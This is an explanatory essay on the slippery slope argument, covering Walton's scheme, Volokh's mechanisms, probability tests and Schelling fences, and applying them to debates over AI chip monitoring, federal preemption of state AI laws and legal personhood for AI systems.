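# The slippery slope argument in debates over AI autonomy, regulation and gradual disempowerment

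## The form of the argument and when it is a fallacy

A company lets an AI system prepare payments for a clerk to approve. A critic objects that the company will next let the system make small payments alone, then large ones, until nobody on the staff could take the work back. The critic may accept the first arrangement and object only to where they expect it to lead.

A slippery slope argument opposes a first step on the ground that it would lead, through later steps, to an unacceptable outcome. Writers usually call the first step A and the feared outcome B. Such arguments are common in disputes over euthanasia, free speech, gun control and genetic medicine. The philosopher Douglas Walton traced their study to Alfred Sidgwick, who described the "thin edge of the wedge" objection in 1910. In *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument*, Walton (2015) also found that the phrase "slippery slope fallacy"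 does not occur in Google's database of books for 1960 and that its use peaked in the 1990s. A fallacy, in this sense, is an argument that persuades people although it should not.

The sorites paradox, or paradox of the heap, resembles a slippery slope argument because both lack a sharp boundary. If removing one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, then anyone who repeats the step often enough must call a single grain a heap. The paradox arises from the vagueness of the word "heap" and involves no decision about what to do, whereas a slippery slope argument warns against a first action because of what would follow from it.

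Slippery slope arguments belong to a wider class, arguments from negative consequences, which reject an action because of its bad effects. A patient who decides against a medicine after reading its side effects is reasoning this way. Most arguments in this class are not slippery slope arguments. In *The Slippery Slope Argument* (2006), the psychologists Corner, Hahn and Oaksford illustrate the difference with cannabis. Someone who opposes legalising it because smoking it damages the lungs is only arguing from consequences. The argument becomes a slippery slope if the objection is that the public would grow more tolerant of hard drugs and might one day legalise cocaine.

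### Walton's scheme

Earlier definitions included a first step, a bad outcome and some process between them. Walton thought they were incomplete because they didn't explain how the process works, so he proposed a scheme with six premises and a conclusion. In his example conversation, Alice, a student, has turned down a free sample of heroin for the moment, and her father Bob wants to give her a better reason than "never take drugs".

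| Part of the scheme | General form | Bob's argument to Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Initial premise | An agent is considering a first step, A. | Alice is considering whether to try heroin. |
| Sequential premise | A would lead to another step, that step to a further one, and so on down to B. | One dose makes the next likely, and the early doses may do no visible harm. |
| Indeterminacy premise | The sequence contains a gray zone, and nobody can say exactly where it begins or ends. | People differ: some become addicted very easily, while others control their use for a long time. |
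| Control premise | The agent can stop until some unknown point in the gray zone. | At first Alice can give up whenever she likes. |
| Loss of control premise | Past that point the agent has to go on to B. | Once she is an addict, she cannot stop. |
| Catastrophic outcome premise | B is a catastrophe to avoid if at all possible. | She may lose her family, career, health or life. |
| Conclusion | The agent should not take A. | Alice should not try heroin even once. |

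Walton adds what he calls drivers, factors that make each further step harder to resist, such as precedent, habit or public acceptance. After the first dose, Alice takes the next few for pleasure, the driver that supports the sequential premise. Later her body adapts to the drug and she keeps taking it for fear of withdrawal, the driver that supports the loss of control premise. Because the driver changes, she cannot learn from the early doses how hard the later ones will be to refuse. She is right at first that she can stop at any time, but she has no way of noticing when that is no longer true.

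Walton allows for exceptions. Medical treatment sometimes rescues an addict, so the scheme supports a tentative conclusion that new evidence can overturn.

Alice could reply that she will stop before the gray zone. Walton answers that Bob never claimed a single dose might addict her. That would be an additional argument, which Bob could make at the risk of sounding like a scaremonger. This answer seems incomplete, because if the gray zone were a safe distance away, Alice would have no reason to refuse the first dose. Her reason has to come from the indeterminacy premise and the drivers together, because she cannot see where the zone begins and every dose weakens the resolve she would need to stop before it.

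Drivers need not be physical causes. In *Texas v. Johnson*, the 1989 flag-burning case, Justice William Brennan asked whether a government that could forbid people to burn the national flag could also forbid them to burn state flags, copies of the presidential seal, or the Constitution. He argued that judges who had to choose among symbols would end up imposing their own political preferences. Walton reads this as a slippery slope argument with four legal drivers: binding precedent, the need to be consistent, the open meaning of terms such as "free speech", and the practice of treating similar cases alike. This example fits the scheme less closely than Alice's case does. A judge who feels bound by consistency has a reason to go on but can still find a distinction in the next case, which is a different kind of difficulty from an addict's.

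### The dispute over the fallacy

Whether slippery slope arguments are fallacious depends a good deal on how a writer defines them. *Slippery Slope Arguments*, a chapter in an open textbook from the University of Arizona, defines the form as a claim that one step will unavoidably lead to bad outcomes, made without clear evidence of how. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people and three language models to rate the logic of news comments, some of which contained fallacies. They used a definition of a slippery slope from an existing dataset and a website about fallacies, in which the links between events are "not only unwarranted" but less and less probable with each step. The accompanying example is a parent who keeps a child locked in a closet because the child would otherwise roam the house, then the neighbourhood, and end up with traffickers.

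Definitions like these make every slippery slope argument a bad one, so Bob's advice to Alice needs another name. People may use the term this way, but they then have to show that a particular warning's links are weak before they can apply the label, and the label adds nothing to that criticism.

Textbooks have disagreed about what the mistake in a slippery slope argument is. Govier (1982), in *What's Wrong with Slippery Slope Arguments?*, found three accounts in them. One concerned vague concepts, another the demand to treat similar cases alike, and the third the prediction of a damaging series of events. She distinguished four types of argument called slippery slopes and held that two of them need not involve a logical error. In a book with more than fifty case studies, Walton (1992) reached the compatible view that some uses of the argument are incorrect, but a correct use can reasonably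 shift the burden of proof to the other side.

The legal scholar Eric Lode argued in 1999 that slippery slope arguments have no single form to judge. According to Walton, Lode's point is that these arguments object to the first step for different reasons, so they are a family of related arguments with no shared structure. Walton's scheme is partly a reply to Lode, though Walton concedes that a conclusive reply would require analysing a large and representative set of examples, many of them from law. His own flag-burning case gives Lode some support, since "loss of control" has to mean something different for a court than for an addict. The scheme is safer to use as a checklist of what an arguer may need to show than as proof that all such arguments share a structure.

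LaFollette (2005), in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, grants that some slippery slope arguments are cogent but advises people to avoid them in moral and political debate because they tend to be vague, they sway listeners too easily, and anyone with good evidence can state it directly. For example, an opponent of a 90 mph speed limit can cite what happened to road deaths after earlier increases. LaFollette also notes that people have often used slippery slope arguments to defend injustice. In 1846 a Protestant preacher argued against freeing enslaved Americans by warning that a black man might then become a governor. The prediction came true, but the premise that this outcome would be terrible was wrong. A critic who questions only whether each step would lead to the next will miss that error.

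The advice works better for speed limits than for heroin. Bob has evidence too, but an overdose statistic alone would not explain why Alice cannot rely on stopping in time. LaFollette's worry about vagueness is harder to dismiss. *Value-impregnated factual claims and slippery-slope arguments*, a 2016 article, adds a related worry. People who already think A is wrong may believe for that reason that it will lead to disaster, and then give the disaster as their reason for thinking A is wrong.

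### A compressed argument and a bright line

Arguments in real disputes are seldom as complete as Bob's. In February 2015 Britain became the first country to allow the creation of babies with genetic material from three people. The procedure addresses faults in the mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy. These faults affect about 100 children a year and are often fatal. Opponents called the decision "the first step on the road to designer babies". *The Economist* replied that approving one procedure does not automatically mean approving others.

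Walton finds both remarks reasonable as far as they go. The opponents had given a first step and a feared outcome, but had not identified any later approvals, drivers, or period in which Parliament would lose its power to refuse. He concludes that their objection fails until they supply these. However, the magazine's reply is nearly as short. It refutes the claim that B follows automatically, but a defender of the slope needs only the weaker claim that B becomes much more likely.

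The opponents might repair the argument by saying that clinics would next ask to correct other inherited diseases, that each approval would make inherited genetic changes more familiar to the public, and that no clear boundary separates curing a disease from improving a trait. People can investigate these claims. Supporters of the procedure can dispute any premise, accept every step but deny that the outcome is so bad, or reply that the argument is an ordinary one about consequences and should be judged as one.

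Walton considers one of the most important critical questions to be whether a bright line can divide the gray zone. A bright line is a rule clear enough that nobody doubts which side a case falls on. The British procedure moves the nucleus of an egg with damaged mitochondria into an egg with healthy ones, so a law might permit doctors to move a nucleus but forbid them to alter the genes inside it. Such a rule makes the indeterminacy premise false because everyone can identify the forbidden step before anyone takes it.

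Walton goes further and lets supporters use this answer before anyone knows where the line will be, because courts routinely make vague terms more precise as they decide cases. This is generous to supporters, because a line nobody has drawn cannot yet stop anything, and even a clear line lasts only as long as those with the power to move it leave it in place.

### Narrow and broad definitions

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), Eugene Volokh, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, uses a far wider definition than the one with six premises. He defines a slippery slope as any situation in which a decision A that a person might like materially increases the probability that others will bring about a decision B that the person opposes. The route from A to B may be logical or psychological, gradual or sudden. B need not be more of the same thing as A, and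 the definition does not require anyone to lose control.

A legislator might accept a public register of powerful AI models but fear that a later legislature would use it to ban some of them in a single vote. Volokh's definition covers this fear, but Walton's does not, because the case has no series of small steps and no gray zone, and the later legislature acts freely. Alice's case, by contrast, fits every part of Walton's scheme but is not a slippery slope on Volokh's wording, because she brings about B herself.

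LaFollette complains that Volokh's account is so broad that it describes every argument from negative consequences. This is an overstatement, because Volokh's definition covers only consequences that are other people's decisions, which excludes a drug's side effects. LaFollette's own version requires "a series of small analogous steps" between the first action and the bad result. Hinton (2020), in *Slippery Slopes Revisited*, finds that even Walton's account does not separate slippery slopes from other arguments about consequences. Hinton prefers an account in which accepting A means giving up a principle that everyone had accepted until then, and that people would need in order to argue against B. In the payments example, the principle might be that a person approves every payment. Once the company has dropped it for small sums, anyone who objects to dropping it for large sums needs a different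 argument.

Supporters of A often point out that a good distinction separates A from B. Volokh thinks this answers the wrong question. Under his definition, the dispute is about how likely other citizens, judges and legislators are to draw the line there, and they may not do so however good the distinction is.

### A test with probabilities

Suppose A brings some benefit and B some harm. Someone who takes A gets the benefit and runs a risk of B. Someone who refuses A goes without the benefit and usually still runs some risk of B, because B can come about in other ways. Subtract one prospect from the other, and A is worth taking when

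benefit of A > harm of B × [P(B given A) − P(B given not A)]

where P stands for probability. The bracket contains the part of the risk that A itself adds. This is ordinary expected-utility reasoning, which weights each outcome by its probability, and Corner (2008), in *The Bayesian Approach to Informal Argumentation*, uses the same reasoning to explain what makes one slippery slope argument stronger than another.

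The subtraction can change the decision. Suppose, for illustration, that the benefit of A is 10 units and the harm of B is 200. If B has a 15% chance with A and a 5% chance without it, A adds ten percentage points of risk, or 20 units of expected harm, and the sensible choice is to refuse A. If B has a 13% chance even without A, then A adds only two points, or 4 units, and refusing A gives up a larger benefit than the harm it avoids. An arguer who shows that B is likely after A must therefore also show that B is sufficiently less likely without A. The bracket can even be negative because, as Volokh notes, A may make B less likely under some conditions.

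Long chains are weaker than they sound. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of reaching the end is about 35% (0.9¹⁰). At 80% a step, it is about 11%. The textbook suspicion of slippery slope arguments is justified to this extent, though a 35% risk may be far too high if B is bad enough. Walton's loss of control premise also changes the calculation. If the agent can no longer stop after the fourth step, the remaining six are close to certain, and the chance of reaching the end at 90% a step rises to about 66%.

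Separate routes to B, by contrast, make it more likely. Volokh lists six ways in which gun registration might lead to gun confiscation. If the six were independent and each had a 10% chance of leading to confiscation, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 47%. Volokh finds only two of them fairly plausible, and with two routes the chance falls to 19%. Routes that depend on the same event, such as one party's election victory, add less than this calculation suggests. So a critic who refutes one route lowers the risk but may not remove it, and an advocate who lists many routes has to show that each is credible.

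The test gives little guidance when the harm is enormous and the probabilities are guesses. If the harm of B is a million units, an added risk of one in 100,000 cancels a benefit of 10 units. Nobody can estimate the probability of political or social change that precisely. Refusing A might also carry an equally small chance of some other catastrophe, in which case the arithmetic alone cannot settle the choice.

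### Why people find such arguments persuasive

People seem to respond to both quantities in the test. In *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011) found that probability had a robust effect on how strong people judged an argument to be. They also proposed that the feared slide might occur because placing a borderline case in a category broadens the category, which makes the next case look more like a member.

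Corner and colleagues studied this in two experiments reported in 2006, each with sixty psychology students at Cardiff University. In one, every student read four slippery slope arguments, about identity cards, voluntary euthanasia, newspaper distribution and postal deliveries to houses with vicious dogs, and rated each from 0 to 10. The researchers varied how likely the outcome was and how bad it was. In the euthanasia argument, the feared outcome was "medical murder". In the likely version, the British Medical Association warned that clear guidelines would be hard to write. In the unlikely version, it promised strict guidelines and said that doctors who broke them would lose their registration. A more likely outcome raised ratings by about one point, and a worse outcome raised them by slightly more.

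The other experiment tested the stretching of categories. Students read about an imaginary dispute in Finland over which areas deserved protection from building because they held an "unusually high number" of large animal species. Areas with 114 and 149 species had not qualified, and areas with 224 and 259 had. One further area also qualified; half of the students read that it had 194 species, and the other half read 218. Of the students asked to classify an area with 179 species, 11 of the 15 who had read 194 called it eligible, and none of the 15 who had read 218 did.

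The remaining students instead judged an argument in which a housing association did not much mind protection for the earlier area but feared that it would lead to protection for the area with 179 species. They gave this argument an average rating of 4 when the earlier area had 194 species and 2.6 when it had 218. The conditions that led one group to stretch the category thus led another group to find the argument more convincing. In the 2011 paper, Corner and colleagues again found that arguments were stronger where people put similar items in the same category. People's confidence in their own classifications also predicted how strong they found an argument, and the strength of this link depended on how similar the two ends of the slope were.

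These results are evidence against the view that slippery slope arguments merely trick listeners, since listeners responded to features that should affect their judgment. The results are weaker evidence that slippery slopes exist in politics. The students classified fictional land by a single number under a vague rule, with no opponents, elections or stakes, whereas a parliament can write a numerical cutoff into the law.

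Anderson and colleagues (2025) later reported in *And the Next Thing You Know* that conservatives, in the American sense, rate slippery slope arguments as more logical than liberals do. The difference disappeared when the researchers removed the step connecting the first action to the final consequence.

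## How one decision makes later decisions by others more likely, in law and AI regulation

People who feel sure they could stop at A may still have a reason to oppose it, because somebody else will decide about B. Wibren van der Burg argued in 1991 that citizens who trust their democracy need not worry much, because if they can stop now, they can stop later, and so they need not stop yet. Volokh answers that the people who decide later will be different from those who decide now, and may allow B.

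### A vote on street cameras

In Volokh's example, a legislature considers putting video cameras on street lamps to deter crime. Under policy A, the police reuse the tapes every day and don't use face recognition. Policy B adds face recognition and a permanent archive. Suppose that, ignoring cost, 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want A and 60% want B, but that 30% of the people in the last two groups think cameras cost too much. Suppose also that changing the law takes 55% support, because a bill has to get through two houses and past an executive. The voters then divide as follows, with 0 standing for no cameras.

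| Voters | Share | Ranking, best first | 0 to A | A to B | 0 to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want as little surveillance as possible, or would like A but find it too expensive | 26% | 0, A, B | No | No | No |
| Find cameras too expensive, but want full use of any that exist | 18% | 0, B, A | No | Yes | No |
| Want A and nothing more | 14% | A, 0, B | Yes | No | No |
| Want as much surveillance as possible | 42% | B, A, 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
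| Total in favour | | | 56% | 60% | 42% |

A direct proposal for B fails with 42% of the vote, while the proposal for A passes with 56%. Once the government has paid for the cameras, the voters who objected to the price want to make full use of them. B then passes with 60%, though nobody's opinion of surveillance has changed.

The 14% who wanted only A now regret their vote. A would have failed without them, and they have ended up with the policy they rank last. They cannot easily go back, because a proposal to remove the cameras would need the voters who disliked the cost. Those voters have no reason to support removal now that the money has been spent, which leaves only 40% in favour.

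The slide happens because 18% of voters have a multi-peaked preference, meaning that they like the middle option, A, less than either extreme. If every voter preferred A to the far extreme, A would be stable. For example, if 30% wanted no cameras, 40% wanted A and 30% wanted B, the moderates could adopt A with the support of those who wanted B, and then block B with the support of those who wanted no cameras.

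Volokh invented these percentages to show that such a slide is possible, and the result depends on them. If 12% of voters had multi-peaked preferences and the other six points belonged to the firm opponents, B would get 54% and fail. Anyone using this argument against a real policy therefore needs some evidence about how many people would switch sides once A was in place.

### Other routes from A to B

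The cameras make B cheaper, and Volokh thinks a gun register could likewise make confiscation easier. Without a register, the police would have to search every home, which would be expensive, unpopular and unconstitutional. With one, they would know which homes to search, and a judge might accept an entry in it as grounds for a warrant. Volokh finds these two routes from registration to confiscation fairly plausible. Confiscation did follow registration in England, New York City and Australia, though he adds that nobody can be sure registration helped cause it.

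A law that people widely ignore can build support for stricter enforcement. In Volokh's example, marijuana is legal, and 20% of voters want to keep it legal but dislike seeing a law flouted even more than they dislike a ban. A strict ban would get only 50% of the vote if proposed at the start. A lightly enforced ban would pass with 60%, and once people flouted it, strict enforcement would also pass with 60%.

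A decision can also change attitudes, because people without the time to study a question take the existing law as evidence of what is right. In 1979 the US Supreme Court ruled that the police did not need a warrant to record the numbers a person dialled. When Congress debated similar tracking of Internet use after the September 2001 attacks, most people on both sides assumed that the telephone decision was correct and argued only about whether the Internet was comparable. Volokh conjectures that this effect is strongest where voters have no firm views and the subject seems to call for experts. Both conditions often hold for AI regulation.

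Other first steps succeed because few people care about them. Because .50-caliber rifles are rare, most voters would not think a ban on them was worth researching. Committed supporters could win a series of such bans even if the public would have resisted a single law that combined them.

A law can also make a later one more likely by shifting political power. Suppose 20% of gun owners and 75% of other voters support a handgun ban, and the rest oppose it. If half of voters own guns, the ban has 47.5% support and loses. If a law requiring costly safety classes gradually reduces gun owners to 40% of voters, support rises to 53%, even though opinion within each group hasn't changed.

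Political momentum depends on how strong a movement appears to be. After the House passed a gun control bill in 1991, Charles Schumer, then a congressman, declared that the National Rifle Association's "stranglehold" on Congress was broken. Legislators who had feared the association now had some evidence that they could safely vote against it again.

### How a precedent carries its reasons forward

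Judges have to justify their decisions, and a justification written for one case can also apply to others. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, by Rizzo and Whitman, treats slippery slopes as chains of arguments in which accepting one argument makes people more likely to accept the next. In its example, cases fall on a scale from 0, the clearest case against taking some action, to 1, the clearest case for it, and a court regards two cases as similar if they are less than 0.1 apart. The court takes the action in a case at 0.95, follows that precedent in a case at 0.9, and then follows the 0.9 decision in a case at 0.85. Continuing this way, it eventually takes the action in a case at 0.1, where it should almost certainly have refused.

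Each comparison in the chain is reasonable. The mistake is to assume that if the first case resembles the second and the second resembles the third, the first must resemble the third. The outcome also depends on which cases come first. If the earliest cases had come from the bottom of the scale, the same way of reasoning would have led the court to refuse the action even where it was plainly right. A court can avoid this mistake by looking at the whole series, but that takes more time than comparing a case with the nearest precedent.

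People also forget the reasons that kept a decision narrow. One of the Supreme Court's three main reasons in the 1979 telephone case was that callers know the company keeps a record of the numbers they dial. That reason did not apply to Internet use. Volokh finds that by 2001 people in the debate no longer mentioned it but still cited the other two, which did apply.

### From compute monitoring to surveillance

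Opponents of AI regulation have made slippery slope arguments for several years. Jeremy Howard warned in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (July 2023) that licensing and surveillance of AI models would probably backfire by "concentrating power in unsustainable ways". The blogger thedavidsj fears in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* that control of the world's computing power could create "a permanent authoritarian society", because whoever ran the system would hold so much power.

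Both arguments depend on the political power mechanism, in which the agency that grants licences, and perhaps the companies that hold them, would gain the means to defend and extend the rules. Both also need a reason to expect that courts, elections and rival governments would fail to restrain the agency and companies. Thedavidsj points to "rapid democratic backsliding", which is relevant but makes the danger depend heavily on when and where a government adopts the controls.

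The dispute became more specific in July 2026, after the AI Futures Project, headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. Semafor reported that the group wants the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier AI research. Each government would need to know where the other's AI chips were and how they were being used. The technology writer Ramez Naam responded, "This is a recipe for authoritarianism." Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes Naam in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, notes that Naam accepted the group's good intentions and objected to the powers its plan would create.

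*AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a mechanism behind this objection. Under the plan, governments would have physical access to almost all the computers that run AI models, through taps on the optical cables, and could read the traffic as plain text. Some consumer services would follow a rule of zero data retention, under which the company stores neither questions nor answers. But the post points out that the plan has elaborate measures to stop either country from leaving the deal and few to make either keep the privacy rule, which the post calls "a completely detachable part of the plan".

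This argument has the same form as the one about street cameras. Officials who could never have got the money or votes to build a system for reading everyone's conversations with AI might use one that already existed. The evidence is a gap in the plan's design. This is more informative than a general distrust of governments, but it doesn't show how likely any government is to drop the rule.

A co-author of the plan replied that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would see less of how they used it. Another commenter noted that the US government can already, in theory, monitor conversations with models on large companies' servers. On both views, B is likely even without A, so A adds little risk. A third commenter answered that the government must currently give a reason for wanting a company's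 records and compel the company to hand them over. Direct access would remove that obstacle, much as a gun register removes an obstacle to searching homes, so the added risk does not seem negligible.

Scott Alexander, who worked on Plan A, defended it in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He compares its chip rules with American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register with the government and submit to inspections, and pharmacies enter each sale in a database. These rules have not led to a police state. Alexander contrasts them with the ban on cocaine, which led to no-knock raids and stop-and-frisk searches. In Volokh's terms, the cocaine ban created a need for enforcement. Chip rules should create less need for it because a few large companies own the factories. *Keep the Future Human* likewise argues that the narrow supply chain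 makes intrusive surveillance unnecessary.

The comparison is persuasive about registering and inspecting chips but less so about the taps, because inspecting a Xanax factory does not give the government access to what patients say to their doctors. Alexander concedes that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts of the plan that concentrate power and leave out the parts that spread it.

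A rule for data centres could create a reason to regulate home computers. Plan A estimates that 5–10% of the world's phones and personal computers, linked together, could train a frontier model. It suggests considering limits on the production of consumer hardware, or a redesign of the chips, if production were heading for about twice its present level. Alexander expects a tax or a design change rather than personal licences.

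Alexander also mentions that the Trump administration introduced several chip controls in January 2026, including identity checks on customers, and that people who later condemned Plan A seem not to have noticed. He sees this as inconsistent. Volokh's account of small changes would also predict that they wouldn't notice, since technical rules attract little attention even from people who care about surveillance.

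Some advocates of chip limits openly want to go further. *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, from If Anyone Builds It, proposes that individuals should not own more than about eight unmonitored H100s, which are powerful Nvidia chips, and adds, "We also advocate a research ban." For such cases, Volokh defends a rule of thumb he calls the ad hominem heuristic, under which voters with little time may presume against a modest proposal from a group that wants a more extreme one. The heuristic helps predict what the group will ask for next, but whether the group gets it depends on the other mechanisms.

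### From federal preemption to no rules

Supporters of regulation also make a slippery slope argument, about federal preemption (federal law overriding state law). In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws aimed at AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That November, Charlie Bullock wrote in *AI Federalism* (2025) that it would have virtually eliminated such regulation "and replaced it with nothing".

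Bullock's sentence describes only what the moratorium would have done immediately, so it is an ordinary argument from consequences. The slippery slope argument is the further claim that Congress would then never fill the gap. In April, The Next Web's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026) raised the possibility that the regulatory vacuum would last "long enough to become permanent".

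Political power is the most plausible mechanism. Companies that grow under few rules have more money to oppose new ones. Leading the Future, a political fund launched by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 and favors uniform federal rules over separate state ones. Supporters of regulation can also bargain with preemption. Bullock notes that, in the ordinary legislative process, Republicans would need Democratic votes in the Senate, so they would have to offer some federal AI policy in return. If Congress gave the industry preemption first, the industry would have less reason to accept that trade later.

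The evidence for permanence is weaker. State legislatures enacted 145 AI laws in 2025, and Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that backs candidates who favour safeguards. Preemption has also not always ended state regulation entirely. A 1978 law stopped states from regulating airline rates, routes and services, but they kept their laws on airport zoning and damaged luggage. Bullock objects to the moratorium's breadth, and he would let Congress override state laws only in areas where it adopts its own policy. He grants that premature regulation can also be hard to undo, so a slippery slope may lead to too many rules as well as too few.

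### From limited legal status to full rights

Legal systems already treat some non-human entities as persons for certain purposes. Companies, for example, can own property, sign contracts and sue. *Should AIs be people too?* (Mark Brakel, 2026) reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed "non-human corporations" in June 2026. Someone might accept this kind of limited status for AI systems and still fear that courts would later give them free speech or other rights that now belong to people.

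In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (April 2026), John Ehrett argues that the slope begins even earlier, with the rights of business corporations. He thinks that because law develops by analogy, existing trends point to "the eventual political recognition of some form of personhood status for AI systems". His argument depends on precedent working as Rizzo and Whitman describe. *Tool or Colleague* describes the same pattern more broadly, with arguments for AI rights following those made for corporations, animals and trees.

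A judge could answer that a company's rights protect the people who own and run it, while an AI system's rights might protect nobody. That is a good distinction, but future judges would have to accept it. Volokh describes a case in which earlier steps did matter. In *Baker v. State*, Vermont's Supreme Court required the state to give same-sex couples most of the benefits of marriage, relying partly on earlier laws that prohibited discrimination and let gay couples adopt children. Commentators had once called it "arrant nonsense" to think that a hate-crime law could lead to gay marriage.

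*Baker* supports the claim that limited recognition can lead to broader recognition, although the court might have reached the same result without those laws. It does not show that broader recognition is bad, and many people welcomed the outcome in Vermont. An opponent of AI personhood has to argue separately that broader recognition of AI would be bad.

A decision can also make later ones more likely when people forget the reason for it. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, argues for giving AI systems rights in order to protect humans. This argument does not require believing that AI systems have interests of their own. But if the public later remembered only that AI systems have rights, as it remembered only part of the telephone decision, people could cite a measure meant for human safety to support claims it was never meant to support.

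Several states have tried to prevent a slippery slope toward AI rights by banning legal personhood for AI systems. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), legislators in 12 states have introduced such bills since 2022. One in Wisconsin would have barred AI systems from marrying or holding any other legal rights, and declared that they are not conscious. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* reports that similar bills have passed in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. These laws could start a slope in the opposite direction, because a voter with no firm view might take the statute as evidence that AI systems cannot be conscious, and keep that belief even if the scientific evidence changed.

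### The slippery slope inefficiency

A ban on every kind of legal status also rules out any limited status that would be useful. Volokh calls this sort of loss the "slippery slope inefficiency", where people reject a beneficial first step only because they fear what others will do next. In the camera example, the voters who want A and nothing more can oppose A to prevent the next step. A then gets 42% of the vote and fails, even though 56% of voters prefer it to having no cameras.

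A guarantee against B can prevent the loss. If the constitution prohibited face recognition and permanent archives, these voters could safely support A, and it would pass. Repealing the guarantee has to require a larger majority than the one that would favour B. Since 60% would favour B once the cameras were up, a statute that 55% could repeal would not be enough, but a rule that required a two-thirds majority to change would hold. The government could also buy cameras that do not work with face recognition software, which would make B expensive again.

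Some opponents of AI controls ask for this kind of assurance. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, would accept chip rules only if they applied to hardware "too powerful to feasibly run at home", however much home computers improved. The equivalent for the taps in Plan A would be equipment that let inspectors verify what a data centre was doing without reading its users' conversations. A promise not to read them would be weaker, because the government could withdraw it.

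Volokh's other remedies include a deal in which each side gains something, so that neither appears to be winning. Bullock's proposal has this structure. Congress might, for example, override state rules on AI whistleblowers while creating federal whistleblower protections. But guarantees can have side effects, and Volokh warns that a constitutional right to own guns might make registration acceptable at first but later persuade people that registration itself is wrong.

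Refusing A is also risky, because voters angered by the refusal of a modest measure may demand the extreme one, as Volokh observes in a footnote to the full version of his article. A moderate AI rule could reduce the pressure for a harsher one by preventing a disaster or by convincing the public that the government was already acting. Alexander expects governments to adopt many of Plan A's restrictions anyway, for worse reasons and with fewer benefits. This is only a forecast, but opponents of the plan who want to avoid the restrictions have to consider whether blocking it would make the restrictions less likely.

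Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggested a way to postpone the choice. The two sides would agree now on a list of warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, and become more willing to slow AI development if enough of them appeared. People who expect none of these events would seem to give up little by agreeing. Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make the agreement and why anyone would honour it, since people have already passed many supposed red lines "almost without a second thought".

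## How values shift with each step, and how fixed limits can stop the shift

A slippery slope can also occur within a single person, if each step changes what that person wants. Alexander (2012), in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, imagines that someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would make him an unstoppable murderer. Gandhi refuses, because he does not want anyone to die. The next offer is $1 million for a pill that would make him only 1% less reluctant to murder. Gandhi accepts, because he would still be very unlikely to kill anyone and could give the money to charity, and then he gets the same offer again.

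Suppose that each Gandhi is comfortable becoming up to 5 points less reluctant, but no more. The original Gandhi would take five pills and want to stop at 95%. But the Gandhi at 95% decides about the sixth pill, and he finds 90% acceptable. Unlike Alice in Walton's heroin example, he can stop at any point, but after each round he no longer wants to. After twenty rounds of five pills, he has $100 million and no reluctance left. If the original Gandhi could bind himself to stop after five pills, he would have $5 million and stay at 95%.

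The slide depends on each version of Gandhi judging the next few pills by his current values and ignoring what later versions will do. If every later Gandhi kept to the original's standards, he would stop at 95%. If each used his own standards but foresaw his successors' choices, he could reason backwards from the end. A Gandhi with 5 points left would give them all up. A Gandhi with 6 points would therefore refuse the next pill, because he would end up losing all 6, one more than he accepts. By the same reasoning, a Gandhi at 12, 18 or any other multiple of 6 would refuse, so the original would take four pills and stop at 96% without any oath. But he would have to know exactly how each later version of himself would think, and a mistake about one of them could move the stopping point.

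Alexander thinks real slopes resemble this one when changing a rule also changes people's opinions about how the rules should change. He suggests that the Catholic Church may keep some traditional practices because giving one up would weaken respect for tradition and make people want to give up more.

### A late night and a coalition of religions

The passing of time can have the same effect as the pill. Alexander describes playing a computer game and meaning to stop at midnight because he has work the next day. At midnight he allows himself ten more minutes, at 12:10 another ten, and he is still playing at sunrise. He attributes this to hyperbolic discounting, in which people value the immediate future highly but hardly distinguish between later times.

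A common formula discounts a future benefit or harm by dividing its size by one plus the delay, measured here in hours. Suppose ten minutes of play at midnight is worth 3 units, and the lost sleep will do 10 units of harm at eight the next morning. At 6 p.m. the play is worth 3/7, or 0.43, and the harm counts for 10/15, or 0.67, so the player plans to stop at midnight. At midnight the play is worth 3 and the harm counts for only 10/9, or 1.1, so he continues. Ten minutes later the comparison has hardly changed.

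Alexander's remedy is to decide early in the evening to stop at midnight, and when midnight comes, to see his choice as either stopping or probably playing all night. Playing for another ten minutes would do little harm only if he really did stop at 12:10.

In Alexander's remaining case, nobody's values change. A country has 51 small religions, each with 1% of the population, and 49% are atheists who hate religion. The Zoroastrians dislike the Taoists, so they go along with a ban on Taoism, and later with bans on Sikhism and Jainism. If members of banned religions drop out of politics, three bans cut the religious side from 51% to 48%. The atheists then outnumber them and can ban any religion they like. This is Volokh's political power mechanism. A fixed limit would again prevent the slide, because the 51 religions could block every ban by agreeing to defend one another.

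In a real country, millions of people with different opinions cannot meet to make such an agreement. They need a Schelling point, an option that stands out enough for people to settle on it without communicating. The name comes from the economist Thomas Schelling.

### What a Schelling fence needs

Alexander calls his remedy a Schelling fence. It is a line on the slope that stands out from the alternatives (a Schelling point) and that people credibly commit in advance to defend. For someone deciding when to stop playing a game, midnight stands out because it is a round number. A player who doesn't think about stopping until 12:01 has already missed that line, and Alexander suggests that "as soon as I finish this turn" may then work better as a limit than 12:10.

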